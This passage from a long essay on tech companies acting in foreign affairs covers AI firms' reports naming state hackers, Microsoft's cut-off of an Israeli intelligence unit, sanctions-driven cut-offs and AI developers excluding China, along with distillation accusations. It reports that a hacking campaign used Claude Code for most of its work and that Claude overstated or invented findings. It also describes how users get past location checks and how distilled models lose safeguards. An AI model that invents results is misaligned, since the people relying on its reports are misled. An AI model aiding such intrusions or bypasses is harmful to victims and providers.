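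No government opened negotiations on Microsoft's treaty. Western states generally held that existing international law already covered cyberattacks, while Russia wanted a new treaty on its own terms. Parts of the idea survived as voluntary commitments. In April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising not to help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses. That November Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace. The United States joined in 2021, but China and Russia have not. Microsoft also helped fund the CyberPeace Institute, which opened in Geneva in 2019 to assist victims and document harm. None of these initiatives has the authority to name a state as responsible for an attack on behalf of the others. Microsoft's part in defending Ukraine is also hard to reconcile with the neutrality implied by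 a "digital Switzerland."

### AI companies start to publish

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft together named five state-linked groups whose accounts OpenAI had closed. Two were Chinese, and the others came from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used the models to translate documents, look up public information, fix code and draft phishing messages, and OpenAI judged that this had given them little extra ability. Microsoft could identify the groups because it had tracked them for years, and OpenAI had records of what they had typed.

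OpenAI publishes reports on misuse. By late 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. Many of its reports concern covert propaganda, and its wording is often cautious. For example, "likely originating from China" describes where the users were but leaves open whether they worked for the government. OpenAI has also made stronger claims, as in February 2026, when it linked accounts to Chinese law enforcement staff who were planning what they called "cyber special operations", including influence campaigns (Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*).

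### The November 2025 accusation

The best-known attribution by an AI company appeared in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November. The company had detected the operation in mid-September, spent ten days mapping it, banned the accounts and notified victims and authorities. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and assessed "with high confidence" that it was Chinese state-sponsored. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

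By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80 to 90% of the campaign's tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each hacking campaign, for example to approve the use of stolen passwords. The estimate leaves out building the software that directed Claude, which Klein called the hardest part. He thought the same work would have taken about ten people without AI, and that it still needed a human operator. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its results. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

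China rejected the accusation at once. On 14 November, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was unfamiliar with the specifics, called the claim groundless, and objected to "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025)).

Independent researchers also complained about the evidence. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without indicators of compromise, other organisations could not check whether the same hackers had attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the report contained nothing defenders could act on. Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to companies and laboratories with which it had sharing agreements, but did not want to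 make them public. SC Media noted at the time that no government had publicly confirmed the attribution.

Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, doubted the espionage explanation. She found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model, whose owner was likely to catch them, when they could have used a private one. She suggested that they wanted the US government to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code was good at the job and the hackers expected to go undetected for a while.

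Anthropic had its own logs, so it is unlikely to have been wrong that somebody used Claude to attack these organisations. But its link to the Chinese state relied on unpublished comparisons with earlier groups. Anthropic also stood to benefit from the story, which presented Claude as capable and dangerous and the company as vigilant. That is a reason to want more evidence, though a false accusation would have been risky because partners held enough of the data to check it.

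### The 2026 reports

Anthropic's next major report, in September 2026, covered operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company published indicators for many of them, including server addresses, websites and fake social media accounts, which addresses part of the criticism. It also relied more on outsiders. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenary group, led it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI tipped it off about one in Kenya.

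In the most serious espionage case, a Russian-speaking actor attacked more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole the mailboxes of drone component manufacturers and spied on hotel guests through the hotels' wireless networks. Anthropic wrote that its attribution was consistent with public reporting that linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft had separately described the hotel technique in July.

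In one case, Anthropic identified individual hackers without establishing who was in charge of them. It traced the team to Changsha, China, and identified two members as university students, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive cyber operations at a Chinese security company. The team scouted foreign government networks, but all its hands-on break-ins targeted victims in China. Anthropic called this espionage but did not say that the state had ordered it.

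Anthropic found that one consultant had used Claude to build Mali's state intelligence service a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, but the platform kept working because it ran on the service's own computers with locally installed models. In such a case, naming the state may be the only action the company can still take.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described accounts, likely from China, that wrote comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. A related network was probably behind false claims that OpenAI had lost control of its users' data. OpenAI was building data centres at the time, and many Americans with no link to China were making the same complaint about electricity bills. The company acknowledged that the public concern was real and that the campaign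 had reached almost nobody. Even so, a company that attributes its critics' arguments to a foreign power has a conflict of interest that Mandiant did not have in 2013.

### What governments gain and lose

Private attribution is useful to governments that can't publish their own evidence. An intelligence agency may have identified an attacker by intercepting messages or breaking into the attacker's network, and publishing what it found would reveal its methods. If the agency gives a security firm a lead, the firm can look for matching traces in its own data and publish those. Eichensehr cites reporting that the US government gave Mandiant information that the firm used in its APT1 report.

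A company's accusation also lets the government avoid making one itself. In 2015 hackers stole millions of personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management. CrowdStrike blamed China, reportedly using technical information from the government, while the Obama administration avoided a formal accusation. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that one had to "kind of salute the Chinese", because American spies would have done the same given the chance. Unlike a company, a government that makes an accusation faces pressure to follow it with sanctions or indictments.

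When a company names the state behind a cyberattack, other victims may gain more than the company's home state does. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its models against telecommunications providers and government databases in Vietnam (The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025)). Vietnam has a long border and extensive trade with China, and would have faced worse consequences for making the accusation itself.

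The arrangement also causes problems for governments. A company decides when to publish without consulting diplomats, and Anthropic's November accusation came two weeks after Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed a trade truce in South Korea. The truce held, but the White House would have had few legal ways to delay publication. Eichensehr also warns of confusion about who is accountable. Once people know that Washington sometimes supplies the evidence, Beijing can treat any American company's accusation as an official one. Anthropic coordinated with authorities during its investigation, and Klein said he could not disclose everything that pointed to China, so outsiders cannot tell whether an intelligence agency contributed.

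### Who gets named

American companies sometimes name actors from countries friendly to the United States. OpenAI exposed a covert campaign by an Israeli firm, STOIC, in May 2024. Anthropic's September 2026 report identified S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, as the likely owner of a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The report also linked officials of the United Arab Emirates, with high confidence, to a covert campaign that used about 300 fake influencer accounts. The campaign's operator drafted testimony for the UN Human Rights Council under the borrowed identity of a Sudanese human rights group, and compiled dossiers on UN investigators who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, had invested in Anthropic earlier that year, which gave the company a commercial reason to avoid the accusation.

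Companies name their home state much less often. The clearest example is from the social media company Meta, which in November 2022 linked a network of fake accounts to people associated with the US military. None of the hacking or influence cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involves the American government. The numbers Anthropic assigns to actors reflect where it expects trouble. Chinese actors have numbers beginning with 1, most Russian state-linked ones with 2 and most Iranian ones with 3. The Emirati operation's number begins with 8, as do those of a Turkish company's election-manipulation platform and an Iranian opposition group.

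This pattern could arise without any political bias. American agencies have their own hacking tools and can buy AI models under contract, sometimes on classified networks that the developer's investigators do not monitor in the same way. A state employee in Iran breaks Anthropic's rules by opening an account. A company might also find American misuse and keep quiet. Readers cannot distinguish between these explanations from published reports, because the reports leave out cases that a company found and decided not to publish.

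Fear of retaliation also affects whether companies name a state. In February 2026 the American security firm Palo Alto Networks exposed a worldwide espionage campaign and blamed a group it called TGR-STA-1030. A draft had connected the group to Beijing, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the firm removed the connection because it feared for itself and its clients, after China had banned the software of about 15 American and Israeli security companies (Claims Journal (2026)). Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell their models in China, so they have less to lose there, but they are not immune to retaliation. China's national vulnerability database has since reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

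*If we can’t name China’s cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves*, an article in The Strategist, argued that companies should serve the national interest as well as their financial interests, in a "patriotic partnership" with Western governments. Such a partnership might have made Palo Alto Networks more willing to name China. It would also give Brazil or Indonesia good reason to discount the company's later reports, since its accusations would then follow its government's policy.

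Chinese accusers are selective as well. The security company Qihoo 360 accused the CIA in 2020 of hacking Chinese targets for eleven years, but a Chinese company could hardly publish a similar report about China's own Ministry of State Security. In October 2025 that ministry accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center with 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons". The ministry said it had evidence but published none with the accusation (Fortune (2025)). Less than a month later, China's foreign ministry dismissed Anthropic's claim for lacking evidence.

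### How much evidence is enough?

In an early article for Defense One, Eichensehr argued that governments rather than companies should accuse states of hacking, because otherwise Washington could lose control of the story and of the legal norms that grow out of it. By 2019 she saw advantages in having many accusers. In June 2016 CrowdStrike blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee. Other firms soon agreed, the US government followed in October, and Britain, Australia and New Zealand did so two years later, so accepting the claim did not depend on trusting any one of them.

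Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law & Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, argued that international law should require anyone who publicly attributes a cyberattack to a state to give enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the claim, a lower bar than proof in court. She also criticised the United States, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom for blocking such standards. States have already accepted a weaker version. In a 2015 report, a UN group of governmental experts, which included the United States, China and Russia, said that accusations against states should be substantiated.

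Mandiant's 2013 report would pass Eichensehr's test. The Ministry of State Security's accusation against the NSA would fail it, as would the public version of Anthropic's November 2025 report, though companies that received Anthropic's indicators privately may have been able to check some of the report. Many of the September 2026 cases do better.

Governments resist the rule because showing evidence can expose their sources, which is also why they find private attribution convenient. Eichensehr warns of a "cyber-CSI effect", named after the television series, in which detailed company reports teach the public to expect more evidence than governments want to release. Companies have weaker grounds to resist because they have few secret sources to protect. But international law mainly binds states, so the rule would affect companies mostly through customers and journalists who came to expect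 evidence.

AI companies' accusations can also be harder to check than Mandiant's were. Outsiders can look up a server address or a fake news site, but the most telling evidence is often a conversation that only the developer holds, and it may contain victims' stolen data. Other developers can check part of an accusation, since hackers often use several models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information about suspected Chinese attempts to copy their models (Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026)). All three are American, though, and Eichensehr thought corroboration carried most weight when it came from accusers in different countries and political camps.

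## Microsoft's cloud terms and the Israeli military

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services it sold to Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, after finding evidence supporting newspaper reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that some Israeli reporters called this the first time a major American technology company had openly imposed sanctions on Israel. Unlike Elon Musk, whose 2022 decisions about Starlink coverage followed no published rule, Microsoft had one and hired a law firm to investigate before announcing its decision.

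### What a cloud provider controls and sees

Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, can rent storage, processing power and ready-made AI services such as translation, all run from Microsoft's data centres. An intelligence agency can use these to store a population's phone calls, turn them into text and search them without owning the servers. Microsoft can disable a customer's account remotely, and a customer without a copy elsewhere then loses its data as well as the software.

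Microsoft has limited knowledge of what its customers are doing. Its billing records show how much storage a customer uses, in which country, and which AI services the customer buys. It also has its own engineers' emails and the customer's requests for help. But it promises not to look at stored files, and customers can encrypt them with keys that Microsoft does not hold. It cannot observe software on a customer's own machines or anything the customer does on a competitor's cloud.

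### The archive of phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli-based outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. They had interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the project grew out of a meeting in late 2021 between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel. Engineers from both sides then built a separate, customised area within Azure. This allowed the unit to go from storing the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers to storing those of almost anyone in Gaza and the West Bank. Its staff spoke of "a million calls an hour".

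By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. The Guardian's sources later said the archive of calls held up to 8,000 terabytes.

Three intelligence sources said that the unit had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. An officer who had served in the West Bank said the army also searched it for an excuse to arrest someone when it lacked a good reason.

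Microsoft denied knowing any of this. It said the 2021 meeting concerned cybersecurity and that Nadella attended for ten minutes. According to the leaked documents, however, the company expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. An intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed what the files were, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio. After publication, the Israeli military denied that Microsoft had been storing or processing its data, but Microsoft's own findings contradicted this within two months.

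### Two reviews with different results

Microsoft had already investigated earlier reports about the Israeli military's use of its technology. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that it had interviewed dozens of employees, read internal documents and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza. Fortune reported that the company did not answer when asked whether it or its outside investigators had consulted the Israeli military.

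The May review depended on employees being candid, and some apparently were not. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) attributes the review's failure partly to the fact that "those who knew most told the least". The Guardian reported more cautiously that senior executives worried Israeli staff had not been fully open with headquarters. Several employees who managed the Unit 8200 projects had served in the unit or were still reservists. Some also held Israeli security clearances, which can restrict what an employee may tell a foreign employer.

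On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look into the Guardian's allegations. Like the May investigators, Covington did not open the customer's files. But the newspapers had reported something specific, a large quantity of data belonging to one unit in one country, and Covington could check that from Microsoft's business records.

### What Microsoft switched off

On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had disabled specified accounts of "a unit within the Israel Ministry of Defense", including some cloud storage and AI services. The investigators had found evidence of Israeli use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith based the decision on Microsoft's standard terms of service, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and said the company had applied this principle in every country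 for more than two decades. He described the decision as an ordinary commercial one, writing that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

Microsoft continued to sell software, consulting, cloud services and AI services such as translation to the Israeli defence ministry. It also continued to help defend Israel against cyberattacks. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used the disabled services legitimately.

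The cut-off probably did the unit little damage. Its archive had apparently left the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said that the unit planned to move it to Amazon Web Services. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian story carried by the Irish Examiner, reports that neither Amazon nor the Israeli military would comment. Israeli officials told local media that they had backed up the data and lost no operational capability. They had an obvious motive to say so, but their account fits the Guardian's timeline. If both accounts are right, Microsoft cut off storage that the unit had already emptied, and the Palestinians whose calls were in the archive gained no privacy.

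### Rules, protests and newspapers

Staff had been protesting for months. In May an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference, and in July a group of 60 investors asked Microsoft to review how it monitored customers who misused its AI. Michigan Public's *Protesters occupy Microsoft office as company reviews its work with Israel's military* (2025) reported that on 26 August police arrested seven people who had occupied Smith's office. That week Microsoft fired four employees over the protests. No Azure for Apartheid, the group behind the protests, wanted Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military, which Microsoft has not done.

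IHRB attributes the decision to outside journalism and the legal review, not to internal dissent. That is mostly right, but the journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and people inside the company. Dissent seems to have been more effective when it reached Microsoft through a newspaper. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not collect because of its privacy commitments.

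Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance was in force throughout the project, but the company did not enforce it until reporters described a violation. Publicity therefore explains the timing of Microsoft's response better than the ban does. The ban helps explain the scope of the response, because Microsoft stopped the services connected with surveillance and kept the rest of the contract, which protesters opposed just as strongly.

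European law may have been another motive. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. IHRB reports that Microsoft was alarmed by its legal exposure in Europe. But no court or regulator had ordered it to act, and Smith did not mention European law in his message. There is no public evidence that Washington asked for the cut-off or tried to prevent it.

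Berger sees cases like this as a useful check on states. In wartime, courts tend to defer to security agencies, and the agencies are poor at restraining themselves, so a company that supplies the infrastructure may be the only outsider able to refuse. But a company that does not look at its customers' files is poorly placed to detect misuse. Microsoft caught a violation that had leaked, and it would probably have missed one that had stayed secret. Berger also asks where such a rule stops, since an intelligence agency can use Word and Excel for surveillance too.

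### The aftermath in 2026

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that the head of its Israeli subsidiary, Alon Haimovich, was leaving for a new career in technology and AI. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, he left after an internal investigation into whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of Azure. Several managers in its governance department also left. Microsoft put the subsidiary under its French office until it found a replacement, and in August it appointed Nati Amsterdam, who had run Nvidia's Israeli business.

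On 4 June Microsoft published a five-page summary of the inquiry and said its findings had not changed since September. It promised closer checks before signing national security contracts and a review of how it manages employees' foreign security clearances. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, a Guardian report by Davies and Abraham (2026), noted that the summary left out the departures in Israel. Human rights groups including Amnesty International had asked the company in May to release its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses.

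The Israeli defence ministry's contract with Microsoft comes up for renewal at the end of 2026. Globes reported that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale and that defence units had already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google.

On 7 December two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over a different set of Palestinian data. Documents from a Microsoft whistleblower reportedly link the company's data centre in Middenmeer to an Israeli government smartphone app that Palestinians use (i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026)). The authority can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for some violations. If it takes up the case, the Netherlands could restrict an Israeli government service because of where Microsoft keeps the data.

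### Project Nimbus

Israel had tried to rule out this kind of cut-off in its main cloud contract. In 2021 it awarded the $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to Google and Amazon over Microsoft. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, reported that secret terms barred the two companies from suspending or restricting the government's access, with financial penalties if they did. The ban reportedly applied even if the companies changed their own policies or decided that Israel was violating their terms of service. Israeli officials had worried that employees, shareholders or foreign courts would press the companies to withdraw. If Unit 8200's archive did move to Amazon, these terms may prevent Amazon from cutting off access as Microsoft did.

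The journalists also described a secret warning system for cases in which a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids the company to tell Israel. The company would pay the Israeli government a sum in shekels based on the foreign country's telephone code, such as 1,000 for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Both companies denied evading any legal obligation, and Israel's finance ministry denied requiring companies to break the law. Google has said that its terms of service apply to Nimbus, which is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on enforcing them. Even if the reported terms are accurate, they offer Israel little protection against the United States, because American sanctions would bind both companies whatever they had promised, as the International Criminal Court discovered with Microsoft.

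### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official". Both of Microsoft's statements can be true if the court remained a customer while Khan lost his account, but they don't make clear whether Microsoft or the court's staff disconnected him.

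The sanctions clearly led Microsoft to disconnect Khan, since nobody has suggested that he broke its terms and the press learned of the disconnection only afterwards. Microsoft still seems to have had some discretion. It told the *New York Times* that it had since changed its policies, and it did not suspend the email accounts of four of the court's judges whom Washington sanctioned that June. If keeping the judges connected was lawful, Microsoft may have had a lawful alternative to disconnecting Khan.

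### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns about 49% of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later, Microsoft cut off the company's email and Teams messaging. Nayara moved its staff to an Indian email provider and sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to cut it off. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court had ruled, and said it was discussing with the EU how to keep them running.

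In this case, EU sanctions led to the cut-off, and Microsoft's interpretation of them determined how far it went. The sanctions apply to companies operating in the EU, where Microsoft has large subsidiaries, but the refinery is in Gujarat. The quick reversal suggests that Microsoft had been overcautious. India had no part in the sanctions, yet for eight days an American company applied European policy to one of its main fuel suppliers. The lawsuit gave Microsoft a reason to reconsider, though its effect cannot be separated from that of the bad publicity in a very large market.

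### Customers look elsewhere

Berger predicted that governments would become wary of relying on private companies, especially foreign ones, if cut-offs like Microsoft's became common. Israel's defence ministry reduced its dependence on Microsoft by moving to two other American companies with more favourable contracts. European governments were more worried about what Washington might order any American supplier to do, which a better contract would not solve.

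In October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. Denmark's digital ministry had announced a move from Microsoft Office to the free LibreOffice that June. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's systems in October, and in January 2026 France told its ministries to replace Teams and Zoom with a French video service by 2027. Khan's email can explain only some of these moves, since Schleswig-Holstein made its decision in 2024, before the sanctions, and partly to save money.

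To reassure its European customers, Microsoft promised in April 2025 to go to court against any government order to suspend cloud services in Europe. But in June the legal director of its French subsidiary told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee that the US government would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval.

Replacing a cloud provider is also much harder than replacing an office program. European companies held about 15% of Europe's cloud market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70%. Chatham House, a London think tank, warns that customers who switch may have to accept less advanced technology and face new security risks from less-tested suppliers during the move.

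### Data centres as military targets

Storing data at home reduces the power of foreign suppliers, but it does not protect data centres from attack. In early March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that a near miss damaged another in Bahrain. Chatham House believes that Iran wanted to complicate military operations and undermine the Gulf states' plans to diversify their economies through AI. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre holding an intelligence archive used to plan air strikes might meet that test, and banks and hospitals renting space in the same building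 would not be able to tell. To reduce this risk, Ukraine changed its law in February 2022, before the Russian invasion, so that the government could store data abroad. It then copied important state records to foreign clouds, including Amazon's and Microsoft's.

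## Closing American models to China

Microsoft cut off one customer after learning how it had used Microsoft's services, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic exclude all of China in advance, regardless of what a particular customer intends. No law required the first exclusions, because American export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China but did not cover chatbot subscriptions. China was also keeping American chatbots out. It blocks ChatGPT, and since August 2023 it has required a security assessment for public AI services that could influence opinion.

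### Checks on location

A developer excludes a country by leaving it off its list of supported countries. To enforce the list, it usually checks the IP address of each request, the country code of the customer's phone number and the country that issued the payment card. A user can get round these checks with a VPN, a foreign phone number and someone else's card, or by paying a reseller. Chinese resellers, known as "transfer stations", open thousands of accounts and forward their customers' requests, so the developer sees only the reseller. Anthropic now asks some suspicious account holders to prove their identity and bans those who fail.

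OpenAI never included China on its list of supported countries, but Chinese programmers could still reach its models through the API, which lets other companies' software use them. In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers that it would block this traffic from 9 July. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) noted that Russia, Iran and North Korea were also missing from the list. The Decoder reported that one developer who tried to comply could not find out which of several projects was responsible for the traffic. After repeated inquiries, OpenAI's support staff indicated that it came from China or Hong Kong.

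OpenAI gave no specific reason for the block, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. Chinese developers including Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu quickly offered to move its Chinese customers to their own models. Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to Chinese businesses from data centres outside China.

### The ownership rule

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced a ban on companies controlled from restricted countries, wherever they operate, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, even if its staff object. It also feared that subsidiaries would build products for the Chinese military or use Claude to train competing models. The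 rule was the first of its kind from an American AI company. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive had told the *Financial Times* the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Suppose a software company is registered in Singapore, employs only people who live there and pays with a Singaporean bank card. It passes every location check, but a company headquartered in Shenzhen owns 60% of it. Anthropic has refused to serve such companies since September 2025. If the Shenzhen company cut its stake to 49%, the Singaporean company would fall below the ownership threshold. Anthropic could still refuse to serve it if the Shenzhen company kept control in another way, such as through a right to appoint most of the board.

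Indirect ownership is more complicated. Suppose the Shenzhen company owns 60% of a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns 70% of the Singapore firm. Multiplying the stakes gives 42%, which is below the threshold. But the broader test of control would still exclude the Singapore firm, because the Shenzhen company controls the holding company, which controls the firm.

Read literally, the rule also covers the Swedish carmaker Volvo Cars, because the Chinese group Geely owns most of it. Sweden and Singapore had no part in the decision.

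Later that month, the US Commerce Department adopted a narrower version, extending its export restrictions on listed companies to subsidiaries in which they owned at least half. Washington then suspended that rule for a year as part of its trade truce with China. Anthropic's rule covered many more companies, and the truce did not affect it. It is a clear case of company foreign policy because it went further than the US government required, and the government could not trade it away.

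### Why a model's answers can transfer its abilities

Anthropic's exclusions did not stop Chinese developers from using Claude. The main dispute since then has been about distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another.

In the original distillation technique, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probability that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next word. Commercial developers do not reveal enough of those probabilities for competitors to do this, but competitors can still train their own models to predict the text that the teacher produces.

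A student model can learn a lot from a stronger model's text alone. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make the example texts more probable, and a strong model's answers are unusually good examples. If Claude repairs a faulty program, the transcript records which files it opened, what it tried and how it tested the result. Anthropic may have used a lot of computing power on trial and error to produce that behaviour, but the student's developer only has to train the student to imitate it. With enough varied examples, the student can also solve problems that were not among them.

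The most valuable outputs for distillation are reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers. Developers hide or summarise these traces partly to prevent distillation. A teacher model can also grade the student model's attempts, and the student's developer can use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, described the limits of distillation. Training on a particular teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. The best models also need large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts, and no quantity of Claude's answers can replace those attempts.

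Anthropic adds that a distilled model does not inherit the safeguards of the model it was trained to copy. In its own experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects.

### The accusations

OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. On 12 February 2026, it sent the US House committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American research and of disguising its methods to evade OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

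Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

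On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two US senators, accusing Alibaba of extracting responses from Claude. It alleged 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers of this kind of extraction. The table gives its latest published minimum for each.

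| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period | What Anthropic alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July 2026 | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July 2026 | Secretly answered its own customers with Claude and kept some of the exchanges for training |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Reported in February 2026 | Copied programming skills, and later ran a reseller through a shell company |
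| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | Secretly sent selected customers' requests to Claude |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Used Claude to clean up copied reasoning and grade its models' answers |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Replayed its users' conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | No figure | No period given | Bought transcripts of other people's use of Claude |

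Some of those who lost out were Chinese. Anthropic reported that one Moonshot customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance data about a person in Chengdu. The customer believed that a Chinese model was analysing the data, but Moonshot had passed the request to Claude. If that is right, Moonshot gave an American company sensitive material that Beijing would not have approved for export.

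Semafor reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed by April to share information that would help them detect distillation. Sharing it is useful because one reseller network may serve several Chinese developers, and those developers can switch models when one becomes harder to copy. Zhipu's staff, for instance, gave up on Fable 5 and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The reported agreement covers detection, but a joint decision about which customers to refuse would be riskier under American competition law.

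Within about two months, the US government took up the companies' complaint, which included a breach of Anthropic's terms of service. In a 23 April memo to federal agencies, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department instructed American diplomats by cable to raise the matter with other governments, TechRadar reported. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

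### The Chinese replies

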